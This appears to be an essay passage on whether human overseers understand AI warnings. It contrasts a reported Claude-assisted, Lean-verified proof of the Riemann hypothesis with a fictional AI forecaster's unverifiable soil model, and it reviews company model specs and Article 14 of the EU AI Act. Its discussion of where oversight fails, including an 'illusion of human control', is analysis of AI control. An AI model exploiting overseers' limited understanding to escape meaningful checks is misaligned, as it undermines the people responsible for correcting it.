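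A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement says what people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, and the checker will accept a proof of it that says nothing about primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was almost certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, mentioned this need for care in a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

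In this case, experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. People therefore had to understand one short definition and trust the checkers with the other 17 million lines.

People have begun to understand the proof itself. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days after the release, an Anthropic employee, his colleagues and Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines. At the same ten seconds a line, that is about 26 days' reading. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Other people published explanations of more than 1,000 pages, but AI helped write them and nobody had independently reviewed them in full. None of the checks had found a serious error.

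In December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era". According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. So the machine check has settled whether the proof is valid, but not whether the institute will count the problem as solved.

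Some mathematicians think the proof should not have been released before its author fully understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called the release "frankly completely outrageous." Nobody was harmed while mathematicians waited for an explanation, but if Prince went ahead with the factory and understood the forecast six years later, it would be too late to save the soil.

### Why a forecast has no such check

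Cora could write her model of the valley in Lean and prove that forty deaths follow from it. A checker would then rule out a mistake anywhere in her 200,000 steps. But it would confirm only that the deaths follow from her premises about how fast the waste spreads, how the microbes respond to it and how the soil affects people's health. Those premises could still be false. If the forecast depended on 20 independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 82%.

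Mathematicians don't face this problem with the Riemann hypothesis because, once they agree on the definitions, there is nothing outside them that a proof must match. A soil model can be consistent and still fail to match the soil. Only measurements can show whether it does, and some of the ones needed are twenty years away.

A similar problem can arise within mathematics when a proof takes some of its premises from elsewhere. Root.cz describes an attempt by the company Axiom Math to extend Alpöge's method to other functions. An independent check confirmed that the new proof compiled and that it assumed three results from other work. Somebody still had to check that these assumptions matched the theorems they were supposed to represent. Cora's proof would need such assumptions about everything in the valley that mattered, and there would be no published theorems to compare them with.

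Prince would also have trouble confirming that her formal statement matched what he meant. He could recognise "forty people die", but the premises would refer to the unnamed property of microbes. He would have to trust her definition of it, and an error in it could make the proof irrelevant to his town.

Overseers can check some warnings in roughly the way they would check a mathematical claim. If a coding agent warns that a command will delete a customer's records, the developer can run the command on a copy. If it warns that a program can enter a forbidden state, the developer may be able to prove whether it can, because the program is written down in full. Developers could use such checks for many of the approvals they give today. The checks become less conclusive as the outcome depends more on things outside the computer.

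### What developers ask of their models and staff

AI companies publish documents on how their models should treat instructions, and these contain something close to the warn-then-comply policy. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to point out when a course of action looks mistaken and to respect the final decision of the person it is working for. Unlike Harms's Cora, Claude may also openly decline to do something it considers wrong, and there are a few things it must never do, whoever asks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models to mention when a person's directions seem to conflict with that person's broader goals and then let the person decide, within limits on harmful requests. They also tell models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question.

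The right to decline restores some of the safeguard that Harms's proposal gives up. But a model can satisfy the instruction to voice a concern by stating it clearly, even if the user doesn't understand it. The closest thing to a duty to be understood is a passage in Anthropic's constitution, which says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. The passage includes no test of whether the human understands.

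The companies' measures of their own research don't set a requirement for human understanding either. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. Bodkin and colleagues point out that under the definition of "leads", a person supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the result, none of which requires understanding it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene in an agent's work, but someone might intervene because they understood a flaw or only because the program crashed. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for assuring the safety of the most advanced AI that makes evidence of human understanding a condition for continuing.

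Such conditions exist in other fields. Regulators test the knowledge of nuclear reactor operators, for instance. Bodkin and colleagues note that those tests concern engineered systems whose principles are well understood, unlike those of the most advanced AI.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to requiring overseers to understand AI systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. According to Bodkin and colleagues, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand what they can and can't do, but the article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must also be able to interpret a system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or disregard it.

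These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that EU legislators postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain other EU laws, or a safety component of such a product, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An AI agent may not meet either condition. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

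Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they have both understanding and control. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Article 14, as these researchers describe it, requires an overseer to understand the system, but neither it nor the companies' documents require the overseer to understand a particular warning before going ahead. Prince might know that Cora's soil forecasts are usually right but less reliable beyond ten years, and that she tends to be cautious. He could then pass a demanding test on her abilities and limits and still think that monthly well tests would protect the town. The law is clearer about his power to disregard what she tells him than about whether he has to understand it first.
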